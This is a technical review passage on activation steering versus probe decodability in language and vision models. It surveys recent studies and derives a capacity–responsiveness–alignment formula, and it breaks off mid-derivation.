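Before the final layer, adding a vector isn't guaranteed to change a concept. Several recent experiments have found concepts there that a probe can read but steering doesn't control. In some cases the choice of vector was the problem, because another vector of the same length at the same layer worked much better. In others, every fixed vector the researchers tried failed.

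### A perfect probe that steers poorly

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) studies how often language models use external tools, such as a program that runs code. The models wrote each step of an answer under a heading, such as "### Reasoning" or "### Code", so the word they chose after "###" determined whether they used a tool. Chen and colleagues recorded the activations at "###" and computed a vector by subtracting the average for "Code" headings from the average for "Reasoning" headings. Adding this vector at "###" should make the model use code less often.

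One experiment on Llama-3.1-70B compared this difference-in-means vector with four others at layer 45. All five vectors were scaled to the same length and used to steer the model on 200 held-out math problems. The AUROC measures how well each vector separates the two kinds of heading.

| Vector | AUROC | Tool uses per problem | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 | 69.5 |
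| Difference in means, with each coordinate rescaled by its spread | 0.961 | 0.405 | 69.0 |
| Difference in means | 0.945 | 0.235 | 69.5 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 | 73.5 |
| Random vector | 0.614 | 1.680 | 74.0 |

Compared with the random vector, the probe removed about 0.4 tool uses per problem and the difference in means removed about 1.4. Tool use is clearly steerable at this layer, so the probe's weak effect must come from its direction. A probe's weights also cancel out other concepts, which can explain this. Rescaling moves the difference in means part of the way towards a classifier's weights and, consistent with this explanation, it slightly improved reading and made steering worse. But the most effective steering vector also read the headings well, with an AUROC of 0.945, so a vector can be good for both reading and steering.

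Some of the probe's accuracy may have come from the required answer format. The instructions required every answer to start with a "Reasoning" heading and asked the model to continue reasoning after a tool call. A probe could therefore often predict the next heading from the previous step, which would improve decoding without improving steering. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out this explanation.

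The comparison also has no unsteered baseline. In the study's main experiment, the same model used tools 3.53 times per math problem without steering and 0.82 times with the difference-in-means vector. Because 0.82 is well above the 0.235 in the table, the two evaluations aren't directly comparable. If the unsteered figure was similar in both, even a random vector cut tool use by about half, which suggests that any disturbance at this marker has a large effect.

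Chen and colleagues tested whether their vector merely suppressed the word "Code" in Llama-3.1-8B. When they renamed the heading to "Action_B", the vector still removed 70.3% of tool calls. A vector computed from answers in JSON removed only 15.5% of tool calls when the model used headings. The effect is therefore not limited to one word, but it does depend on the format.

A probe's accuracy can't identify the best vector for steering, because many probes with different directions can be equally accurate (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026). *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text, perfectly separated navigation problems from Boolean logic problems. The two kinds of problem use such different words that even random directions separated them with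 82.5% accuracy on average. A difference-in-means vector that had a very strong effect on the model separated them with only 54.0% accuracy.

The *AxBench* benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting and steering concepts in the Gemma-2 models. Difference-in-means vectors were the best at detecting concepts, but prompting steered the models better than any method that edits activations. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, cites this as evidence of a gap between reading and steering. This gap differs in kind from the one in the tool-use study, because a prompt isn't a vector. The success of prompting shows that the models could express the concepts, but not that a better steering vector exists.

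### Medical errors that steering doesn't correct

Liu's own experiments concern wrong answers to multiple-choice medical questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step. If at least six of the ten answers were correct, Liu labeled any wrong answer longer than 200 tokens "overthinking", and nearly all the wrong answers were that long. The model usually gets these questions right, which makes its occasional errors plausible candidates for correction by a small intervention.

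Overthinking was only moderately decodable. A probe at the last token distinguished it from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, but always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7%. The abstract reports the 71.6% as "balanced accuracy", which averages the accuracy on the two classes, but the body gives 62.3% for that measure. The probe detected only 34% of the overthinking cases. Overthinking was easier to distinguish from correct answers, with 81.5% accuracy at layer 17.

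Liu tried 29 steering configurations, which fall into five families:

- adding difference-in-means vectors
- adding a probe's weights
- steering at several layers at once
- steering with up to five directions together
- using vectors from the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer

The table gives results on 1,273 test questions, along with three interventions that didn't add a fixed vector.

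| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vector for the detected type of error | −0.2 |
| Such vectors at three layers | +0.2 |
| Such vectors at five layers | −1.6 |
| Vectors from the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Vector shared by all types of error | −12.1 |
| Removing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Removing a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 |
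| Small nonlinear network trained to edit the activation | +2.8 |

In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering with these vectors changed between 38% and 56% of the model's answers, but it introduced at least as many errors as it corrected. A vector for refusing requests worked as intended in the same code, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the failure to improve the answers.

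Removing the overthinking direction corrected 131 answers and broke 177. Removing random directions did no such damage, so the model apparently uses something along this direction, unlike the phrase boundaries in BERT's final activations. Liu attributes the damage to entanglement. About 88% of the overthinking vector is shared with a general direction from wrong answers to correct ones, so changing it may disturb the computation that produces correct answers. Liu grants that the direction might itself be a necessary part of correct reasoning, which would explain the damage equally well. The evidence from erasure is also weaker than the abstract suggests. It names LEACE, an established method of concept erasure, but the experiment used a simpler projection. A version that adjusted for the variance within each class lowered the score by 2.1 points, which could be due to chance.

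Correctness is also difficult to steer with a fixed vector. A vector for Spanish can push every text the same way, but the correct answer may be A for one question and C for the next. A fixed vector can correct both only if it triggers a general process, such as more careful checking. And an answer's label depends on the model's nine other answers to the same question, which no single activation contains. So the failure is less surprising than a failure to steer language would be.

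Other methods could correct some of the errors. Taking the majority vote of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, to 72.7%. The nonlinear network gained less, correcting 140 answers and making 104 right answers wrong, but it did better than any of the vectors. A probe for correctness was also useful for predicting which test answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five measures of the model's uncertainty. Accuracy on the 60% of answers that the probe rated highest was 72.3%, 5.5 points above the overall figure.

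### A readable distinction with no effect on bets

People tend to take more risks after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, and fewer after they settle it. Economists call this the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 4B represents the distinction between paper and settled outcomes, and whether that representation influences its bets.

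They computed a difference-in-means vector at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts. The settled version scored higher along the vector than the paper version in 91.1% of 756 new pairs, and in 80.6% of the 324 pairs about gambling and finance that they used for steering.

Each steering prompt asked the model for a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. Walsh and Barkett scaled the vector to length 1, multiplied it by strengths from −50 to 150 and added it at the last token. The median change in both answers was zero at every strength. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs at positive strengths, but it also rose by 12 francs at −50, where it should have fallen. These figures cover only the prompts that got usable answers both with and without steering, which were between 473 and 483 of the 648.

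Walsh and Barkett argue that insufficient strength is an unlikely explanation because steering at −50 produced no reversal. That doesn't follow, since a push that is too weak would fail in both directions. Their activation measurements are better evidence. On the gambling and finance prompts, the two versions differed by an average of 137 along the vector. If that figure uses the same scale as the steering strengths, the strongest push was slightly larger than the natural difference.

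A more serious problem is that a bet doesn't directly express the concept. If Gemma's bets don't depend on whether a loss is settled, even a vector that changed this concept perfectly would not change the bets. Walsh and Barkett's behavioral tests, which pooled 25 models, make this a real possibility. The models responded to how prompts described past gains and losses, but not as people do. For example, larger settled losses led to larger bets.

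Walsh and Barkett also ran a more direct test, in which Gemma classified each outcome as "realized" or "paper". It chose "realized" for 14.0% of the prompts without steering, 19.8% with steering at strength 100 and 12.0% at strength −100. The shifts were small but in the intended directions. The test is still hard to interpret, because the model's accuracy without steering was only 52.0%, close to chance, and some prompts repeated the instructions by mistake. Walsh and Barkett claim their negative result only for one model, one layer, one vector and one token position.

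### Arithmetic that a probe can grade

Searching for steering vectors in a large model takes a lot of compute, because the model must write new answers to test each candidate. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, therefore trained a transformer with only 3 million parameters on a number puzzle. The model must combine some of six given numbers to reach a target, and it can write "BACK" to undo a move. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, it can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. If it begins by multiplying 6 by 75, it has to undo that move. After each move, a program can check whether the target is still reachable, so every intermediate step has an exact label. The trained model solved 71% of the puzzles.

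Early in the solution, linear probes could predict better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model with probe weights, differences in means, and vectors that they optimized directly. To optimize a vector, they froze the model and adjusted the vector to raise the probability of a correct final answer. This method doesn't rely on a probe or on class averages, so it could find a useful steering vector that is unrelated to the directions that predict correctness.

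Nwadike and colleagues tested steering in 236 settings, each on 256 or 512 puzzles, and found no consistent improvement. When they steered attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that move information between tokens), the best result with a difference-in-means vector was 5 of 256 answers corrected and 4 right answers broken. An optimized vector corrected 5 and broke 3, while probe weights at all 22 heads corrected 3 and broke 7. More frequent steering changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. Some vectors did change the length of the solutions and the number of times the model backtracked.

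This search was the broadest among these studies because it included optimized vectors, but their failure is not conclusive. The optimization raised the probability of a correct answer after text the model had already written, whereas in the test the model wrote a new solution. Different puzzles also have different answers, so a successful vector would again have to improve reasoning in general. The tests could easily miss a small benefit, because a gain of one percentage point on 256 puzzles is only two or three more correct answers.

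### Counting objects in images

A vector can also fail to steer a model because it acts at too late a layer or at the wrong token. Huang and Chang (2025) studied this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* by training a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes in an image. The transformer divides each image into patches and processes them as tokens. Each shape was either a square that filled one patch or a rectangle that filled three. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the whole image, and the final classifier uses this token to produce the model's answer. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training and test images.

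To find out which tokens affected the count, they used activation patching, copying activations from one image's run into the same layer of another's. In their main example, one image contains objects A and B, and the other contains only A. The results depended on the depth of the layer:

- In early layers, copying B's activations into the image without B changed the count from 1 to 2. Copying the blank patches in the opposite direction changed it from 2 to 1.
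- In middle layers, copying A's activations also changed the count to match the image they came from.
- In the final layers, only copying the CLS token changed the count.

The result for the middle layers is surprising because object A is the same in both images. By that depth, its activations must have contained some information about the rest of the image.

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single token. In the early layers, the probes did poorly on every kind of token. In the middle layers, accuracy rose above 90% for the CLS token but stayed much lower for object tokens, which reached 90% only in the final layers. So the object tokens affected the model's answer when the count was only weakly decodable from them, but not once a probe could read it accurately. In the middle layers, the count was also readable from the CLS token, but copying that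 token didn't change the answer.

Attention may explain both findings. In the middle layers, it may still be moving information from the object tokens to the CLS token. An early change to the CLS token would then have little effect, because later layers keep writing to it. By the final layers, the transfer would be over, and the model would no longer use the count that remains in the object tokens. Huang and Chang call this account preliminary, but part of it follows from the architecture. After the last attention layer, information can't move from an object token to the CLS token, so adding a vector to an object token can't change the answer, however well the token encodes the count.

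Tests with more objects suggest that the middle-layer tokens contain only partial information about the count. One image contained a rectangle and two squares, and another contained only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activations from the first image into the second raised the count from 1 to 2 at layers 7 and 8, but never to 3. Huang and Chang report the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

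Patching replaces an entire activation, whereas linear control adds a fixed vector, so the middle-layer effect doesn't show that any single vector would change the count. Patching's failure in the final layers is stronger evidence against control than the failure of one steering vector would be, because patching transfers every difference between the two activations, whether linear or not. It is less certain that the count is only weakly decodable from the middle-layer object tokens. The probes had 750 training images for ten classes and 768 coordinates, and more data or a nonlinear probe might have recovered the count more accurately.

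### Answers that are readable before the reasoning starts

In other experiments, the same vector works for both reading a concept and steering it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded the activation just before the model began reasoning and computed a difference-in-means vector between questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no".

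Activations along this vector predicted the eventual answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 for questions about anachronisms and social behavior, 0.808 to 0.961 for sports, and 0.688 to 0.878 for logical deduction. Written reasoning improved accuracy most on logical deduction, so the models were probably still working out the answer as they wrote, which would explain the lower figures.

Cox and colleagues then added the vector at every token the model generated, pushing correct "yes" answers towards "no" and correct "no" answers towards "yes". The abstract of another version of their paper, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that this changed the answer in over 50% of cases. A model too disrupted to reason would guess between the two options and change its answer half the time, so the figure needs a baseline. With random vectors of the same length, orthogonal to the original,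 the rate of changed answers levelled off at about 50%. Steering with the difference in means was more effective than this baseline in every combination of model and task, and the gap was widest in the two largest models, where random vectors had less effect.

The written reasoning sometimes changed to support the new answer. One steered model claimed that Lionel Messi was a basketball player to justify its conclusion about a sentence on sports. Cox and colleagues take such invented premises as evidence that the model could still reason coherently. A language model classified a sample of 200 steered responses and found 47 with false premises that supported the conclusion, 40 with correct premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 with both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. A large part of the effect may therefore come from general disruption.

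It is also unclear whether the vector changed the model's reasoning or only its answer. Cox and colleagues added it throughout the response, including where the model states its answer, so it may have favored "yes" or "no" directly at that point. They suggest stopping the intervention before the final answer to separate the two effects. Either way, the vector controls the answer to some extent, and it came from activations that precede the reasoning.

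The result did not extend to GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained specifically to reason before answering. Its answers to the questions about anachronisms could be read in advance with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering changed them barely more often than random vectors did. Cox and colleagues tested only one such model, but they speculate that these models depend more on the reasoning they write. If so, the early answer would be another case of information that can be read but has little influence on the output.

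### What a failed search can show

None of the negative results proves that a concept is uncontrollable. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and 29 configurations built from a few related vectors cover very little of that space. A wider search can reverse a negative result, as it did for many concepts in Wu, Zhao and Chen's experiments on Qwen3. Llama-3.1-70B's tool use would also have looked hard to steer if Chen and colleagues had tried only the probe.

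But this objection has limits, because someone who claims that every readable concept has an effective steering vector can always answer a failed search by asking for a longer search. The failures are also evidence against a common, more specific inference, that a vector which reads a concept well will also steer it. One clear counterexample would refute that inference, and the tool-use study comes close to providing one. Its probe separated the headings perfectly but had less than a third of the effect of another vector of the same length.

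In principle, a researcher could test all directions at once for small pushes. The effect of a small vector v on question i is again about gᵢ·v, where gᵢ is the gradient of the desired output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. The average effect over all questions is

ḡ·v ≤ ‖ḡ‖‖v‖, where ḡ is the average of the gradients.

Among small vectors of a given length, one pointing along the mean gradient ḡ works best on average. If the gradients point in similar directions, ḡ is long and a useful vector exists, but if their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel. For 400 unrelated gradients of length 1, ḡ would have a length of only about 0.05. Finding such a short ḡ would be better evidence against linear control at a layer than a list of failed vectors, though it wouldn't rule out control with larger vectors. The directly optimized vectors of Nwadike and colleagues come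 closest to such a test.

Liu combines the 29 medical results to make a stronger case against an effect. Each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting an effect, but Liu calculates that if the true benefit were 2.5 points or more, the probability of all 29 results being near zero would be below 10⁻¹⁵. The calculation overstates the evidence if it treats the tests as independent, because they share a model, a set of questions and many of the same activations.

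The evidence is also recent and mostly small in scale. The tool-use study and the study of answers before reasoning are workshop papers, which usually receive lighter review than full conference papers. The medical, realization-effect and puzzle studies are preprints that don't name a peer-reviewed venue. Liu's main steering tests used one model with 8 billion parameters, Walsh and Barkett's used one with 4 billion, and the most thorough search used one with 3 million.

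## Three conditions for a direction to change the output

A vector can fail to steer because later layers barely respond to it, because it promotes the wrong words, or because the context makes the right words very unlikely. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) derives a formula with one factor for each case and measures all three in four language models.

A concept is defined here by a list of tokens that express it. For refusal, the list might include "cannot" and "won't". Let r be a vector with a 1 for every token on the list and a 0 for every other token, and let p be the model's next-token probabilities. The concept's total probability is P = r·p. We want to know how much P changes when we add a small vector v to an activation h.

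### From a displacement to a change in probability

The layers above h turn the displacement into a change in the logits. For a small v this change is approximately

Δz ≈ Jv,

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to h. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary.

The softmax then turns the logit changes into probability changes. The probability of token y changes by

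Δp_y ≈ p_y(Δz_y − Δz̄), where Δz̄ is the average of all the logit changes, weighted by p.

A token therefore becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than this average, and its gain is proportional to the probability it already has. Adding up the changes for the tokens on the list gives

ΔP ≈ Σ p_y r_y Δz_y − P Δz̄ = Cov(r, Jv),

the covariance between being on the list and gaining in logit, again with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

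ΔP ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv).

Shafran and Geva call the first factor capacity. It measures how unevenly v changes the logits, and so how much v changes the output overall. The second factor is the concept's responsiveness, which equals √(P(1 − P)). It is highest, at 0.5, when the concept has half the probability, and is close to zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain. The third factor, alignment, is positive if v tends to raise the logits of the concept's tokens relative to the others, and negative if v tends to lower them.

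### An example with three words

Suppose a model's vocabulary contains only "hola", "bonjour" and "hello", in that order, and the concept is Spanish, so r = (1, 0, 0). The table gives five invented cases. Its last two columns compare the formula's predicted change in P with the exact change, in percentage points.

| Case | p | Δz | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Predicted | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
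| Only "hola" gains | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.040 | 0.40 | 1 | +1.60 | +1.65 |
| All gain equally | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| "Hola" is very unlikely | 0.0001, 0.49995, 0.49995 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Only the other words change | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.089 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| The other words gain more | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.40 | −1 | −1.60 | −1.55 |

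In the second case, every logit rises by the same amount, so the output probabilities don't change, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. In the fourth, the vector has more than twice the capacity of the first one, and all of it goes into moving probability from "hello" to "bonjour". In the last case, the logit of "hola" rises but its probability falls.

The factors are not fully independent. In the third case, making "hola" unlikely lowers both responsiveness and capacity, because both standard deviations weight tokens by the same probabilities. Shafran and Geva found that low responsiveness rarely occurs with high capacity in real models.

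Because r contains only zeros and ones, the covariance also has a simpler form:

ΔP ≈ P(1 − P) · D,

where D is the average logit gain of the concept's tokens minus that of all other tokens. D is also the first-order change in the concept's log-odds, log[P/(1 − P)]. In both the first and the third case D is 0.1, and the odds of "hola" rise by 10.5%. Low responsiveness is therefore not a defect of the vector. It limits the change in probability, while an experiment that measures log-odds, as Wu, Zhao and Chen's comparison of Paris with Tokyo did, may find a full-sized effect.

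### How few directions the output responds to

The square of capacity can be written with a single matrix:

σ(Jv)² = vᵀGv, where G = JᵀFJ and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

G is a sensitivity matrix for the activation: adding αv to the activation changes the output distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about ½α²vᵀGv. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had already derived the same matrix to design steering vectors. At the final layer, G becomes the unembedding covariance that Park and colleagues use for dual steering. If every token is also weighted equally, G becomes the Cov(γ) of the causal inner product.

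Shafran and Geva computed G for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at five depths between 20% and 95% of the way through each model. As a check, they added vectors in 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and the predicted divergence closely matched the observed one.

The eigenvectors of G are perpendicular directions in activation space, and each eigenvalue λᵢ measures the output's sensitivity along one of them. To count how many directions matter, Shafran and Geva use

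(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

which equals 10 if ten eigenvalues are the same and the rest are zero. The median was between 23 and 47 in the four models, or about 0.7 to 1.2% of the activation's dimensions. It was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in late ones.

Part of this concentration comes from the softmax. If only ten words are plausible next, the output can vary in only about nine independent ways, regardless of the layers. But p is the same at every depth, so the difference between early and late layers must come from J.

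Wang and colleagues could compute G exactly in GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model. Its eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions, and the median effective rank was 2 to 17% of the dimensions, depending on the layer. Their figure for two models with 8 billion parameters was below 0.2%, but they used an approximation that kept only 50 of 4,096 directions, which capped the figure at 1.2%.

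Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof about equivalent steering vectors assumes that some displacements leave the output unchanged. These measurements show that in a single context most directions have almost no effect on the output, but the effect isn't exactly zero.

Vectors for concepts have more capacity than random ones. Shafran and Geva scaled all vectors to the same length and added up capacity over the current token and the next eight. Difference-in-means vectors had 26.4% more capacity than probes and 90.4% more than random directions, while probes had 37.6% more than random directions. These figures don't multiply out exactly, perhaps because each is the median of a separate comparison. A capacity gap of 26.4% is too small to explain results like those for tool use in Llama-3.1-70B, where the difference-in-means vector had over three times the effect of the probe. If the gap is similar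 in that model, most of the difference in effect must come from alignment.

### Words the context already allows

Shafran and Geva studied responsiveness by steering with difference-in-means and random vectors and recording which tokens gained probability. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the gains went to tokens that had been among the most likely 2.5% before steering. Probability moved outside this group mainly when steering was strong enough to damage the text, and in Gemma and Qwen it mostly stayed within the group even then.

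They conclude that the context limits what any vector can promote, since random vectors showed the same pattern. The limit is fairly loose, because Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and the top 2.5% therefore contains about 3,200, enough to include many of the words that could express a concept. These tokens also already have nearly all the probability, so a moderate change to the distribution would mostly move probability among them.

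### The best direction changes with the context

For a given activation, the direction with the highest alignment has a formula like that of a regression:

v* ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹JᵀFr,

where the small number λ keeps the inverse stable. Shafran and Geva computed v* for each concept in eight neutral contexts. In early layers, the directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly orthogonal. In later layers they were more similar, but their average cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most models.

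Low similarity alone would be weak evidence, because two vectors can differ greatly in directions that don't affect the output. Shafran and Geva therefore also took the best direction from one context and measured its alignment in another. In early layers, its alignment was less than a tenth of that of the second context's own best direction, and in later layers it was at most 40%.

The effect of adding a vector also depends on the token where it is added. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the last token had the highest capacity, but a difference-in-means vector for green had an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Adding the vector at "green", seven tokens earlier, had 3.2 times the first-order effect on the probability that the model answers "green" as adding it at the last token.

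Whether a direction controls the output therefore depends on the context and the remaining layers as well as on the direction itself. J depends on the activation and the later weights, and p depends on the context.

FishBack shows that adapting the direction to the context can help. Wang and colleagues compute a direction from G at the current activation, take a step along it, and repeat. Their formula is close to the one for v*, but uses a probe at the final layer instead of the token list. The resulting direction gives the smallest overall change in the output for a given change in the concept. They steered verb forms, such as "run" to "runs", and compared methods at the same concept probability. The typical steering method changed the probabilities of unrelated tokens 1.4 to 6.5 times as much as FishBack did in GPT-2 Small, and 1.8 to 3.6 times as much in early and middle layers of the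 larger models.

Much of this advantage may come from recomputing the direction. When Wang and colleagues replaced G with the identity matrix and kept the rest of the procedure, the disturbance was 1.3 times FishBack's in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times in Qwen3-8B. G made no significant difference at the deepest layers they tested in the two larger models.

### When one factor is low

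The main experiment tests all three factors at once, using 16,000 passages of web text and 50 concepts that range from expressions of trust to geographic locations. Shafran and Geva added each concept's difference-in-means vector at one of the last eight tokens of a passage and measured how much the concept's probability changed at the end of the passage. They then compared cases where a factor was in its top quarter with cases where it was in its bottom quarter.

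When capacity alone was low, the effect was 84% smaller than when all three factors were high. Low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, the vector could suppress its own concept. When all three factors were low, the vector had almost no effect.

Since the first-order effect is the product of the factors, a low factor reduces it. The experiment adds evidence that real interventions follow this approximation. Exactly one factor was low in 26 to 31% of the retained samples, so a single low factor is a common obstacle. The 95% figure is weak evidence about steering vectors, because a small intervention can only slightly increase the probability of a concept that was very improbable to begin with.

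Shafran and Geva also ran a more informative test on generated text. At every step, they used the product of the factors to choose a quarter of the token positions and added the vector only there. Steering at the positions with the highest predicted effect gave a better combined score for concept and fluency than steering at random positions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and depth. The average improvement was 44%. The formula can predict where a given vector will work, but calculating it requires derivatives through the rest of the model for every new token.

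### Probes confined to sensitive directions

If an ordinary probe points partly in directions that later layers ignore, removing those directions should make it steer better. Shafran and Geva test this with what they call causal probes. For each concept and layer, they

1. compute G for the training examples, for the current output and up to seven later ones, and average the results;
2. keep the 128 directions to which the output is most sensitive on average;
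3. train a linear probe whose weight vector must lie in the space of these directions.

Each probe's weight vector was used for steering, and a language model scored the resulting texts for the concept and for fluency. Causal probes improved the median score by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. The causal probes' median accuracy at detecting the concept was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. About 3% of the activation's dimensions therefore contained most of the information a probe needs.

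Causal probes improved only on ordinary probes, which are poor steering vectors. They often did about as well as difference-in-means vectors, which take much less computation. It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on sensitivity, because confining a probe to any small set of directions can bring it closer to a concept's encoding direction. The restriction makes it harder for the weights to cancel other concepts, much as a penalty on large weights does. Shafran and Geva did not report a comparison with probes confined to 128 random directions, or to the 128 along which activations vary most. Such a comparison would help separate the effect of sensitivity from the effect of using fewer directions.

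### Large steps, vague concepts and averages over contexts

The formula describes small steps, but useful steering often requires large ones. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies how the output changes over the whole range of α. It proves that, in a simplified model, the probability of most individual tokens rises to a peak and then falls, while the target concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve. Eleven real models mostly showed the same patterns.

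The S shape fits the formula for small steps, because if D grows in proportion to α, then P changes at a rate proportional to P(1 − P), which produces an S-shaped curve. A concept with low responsiveness starts on the flat part at the left, and strong enough steering can move it to the steep part. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that at very large strengths a transformer's output stops depending on the prompt, because normalization leaves only the direction of the steering vector.

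Large changes in the output can also be erratic. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines second derivatives of a loss that measures the target behavior. Steering along the directions with the greatest curvature reversed the intended behavior in all 36 conditions, for 53 to 100% of inputs. Some of these directions may also have high capacity, because G is part of the second derivative when the loss is a log-likelihood. High capacity is then a risk as well as a requirement, because it amplifies both the intended and unintended effects of a vector.

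A more basic limit is how a concept is defined. A language model completed 304 openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once neutrally and once for each concept. The list for a concept contains every token that appeared in its training completions but never in the neutral ones. Only 243 neutral completions were used for training, so many ordinary words must have been missing from them by chance. Any of those words that appeared in a completion about trust would count as expressing trust. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, who also treat concepts as sets of tokens in their theory, concede that abstract concepts rarely correspond to well-defined sets. Correctness doesn't correspond to one, so the formula can't be applied directly to the medical questions or the number puzzles that resisted steering.

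A fixed list also misdescribes directions that carry out an operation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gives the example of a feature that supports copying. It promotes a different word in each context, because the context supplies the word to copy. Its effect would look inconsistent if measured by alignment with any one list, even though it performs the same operation each time.

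Finally, one fixed vector can still steer a model even though the best direction varies between contexts. The best direction for one context may transfer worse than a direction chosen to work in many. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) computes one vector for each word from Jacobians averaged over contexts. In 18 of 19 language models, adding a word's vector halfway through the model made that word the most probable of 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100% of the 300 words tested. A first-order prediction of the effects on all the other words had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured effects. However, each vector promotes a single word, the easiest kind of concept to define by a list, and broader concepts may depend more on context.

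## Directions that steer without being readable

Some vectors change what a model writes even though a decoder does not detect the result in its activations. There was a hint of this in Huang and Chang's counting model, where object tokens affected the answer before a probe could accurately read the count from them. The best-studied cases are function vectors, which make a language model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital.

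### A vector for a task

A language model can work out a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", it writes "slow", though the prompt never mentions opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of the model that pass the task on. They used prompts with incorrect examples, which made the right answer less likely. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The most influential heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples. The sum of those heads' average outputs is a function vector, and adding it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

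The same antonym function vector turns "hot" into "cold" and "big" into "small", so it can't contain either answer. *Steering off Course* tested function vectors and two other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found large differences in effectiveness. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports that function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions about the same concept are nearly orthogonal. The attention heads that encode a concept consistently across formats are mostly not the ones that make up function vectors.

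### Steering compared with the logit lens

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared function vectors with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to an earlier activation. The study covered 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, plurals and the first letters of words, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

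For each task, Nadaf computed a function vector as a difference in means, taking the average final-token activation over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average over the same inputs without examples. Each task had eight templates, or ways of phrasing the prompt, giving 56 ordered pairs of different templates per task and 4,032 pairs over all tasks and models. The vectors usually worked on templates other than the one they came from. In base Llama, antonym vectors scored 73.8% on their own template and 74.4% on others, although the score for translation into Spanish fell from 83.3% to 65.6%.

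To test decodability, Nadaf applied the lens to prompts without examples or steering. An answer counted as decodable if its first token was among the lens's ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of inputs at some layer. Steering counted as successful if more than 10% of the resulting answers were correct. The table gives the number of task-model combinations in each category.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
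|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

One of the widest gaps was for capitals in base Llama. With the best template, a function vector at layer 4 produced the correct answer 88% of the time, but the lens recovered the capital for at most 5.6% of countries.

According to Nadaf's abstract, steering works best at layers 2 to 8, and answers become readable at layers 28 to 32. The averages in the appendix are less extreme. The best steering layer was around 11 to 13 in Llama and Mistral, which have 32 layers, and 21 in Gemma, which has 42. When an answer did become readable through the lens, it was typically 12 layers after the best steering layer.

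### Why the vector need not resemble the answer

Nadaf concludes that a function vector works like an instruction, which the later layers carry out. Suppose an activation contains a country x and a number t for how strongly the context calls for a capital. A later layer then adds

t · g(x),

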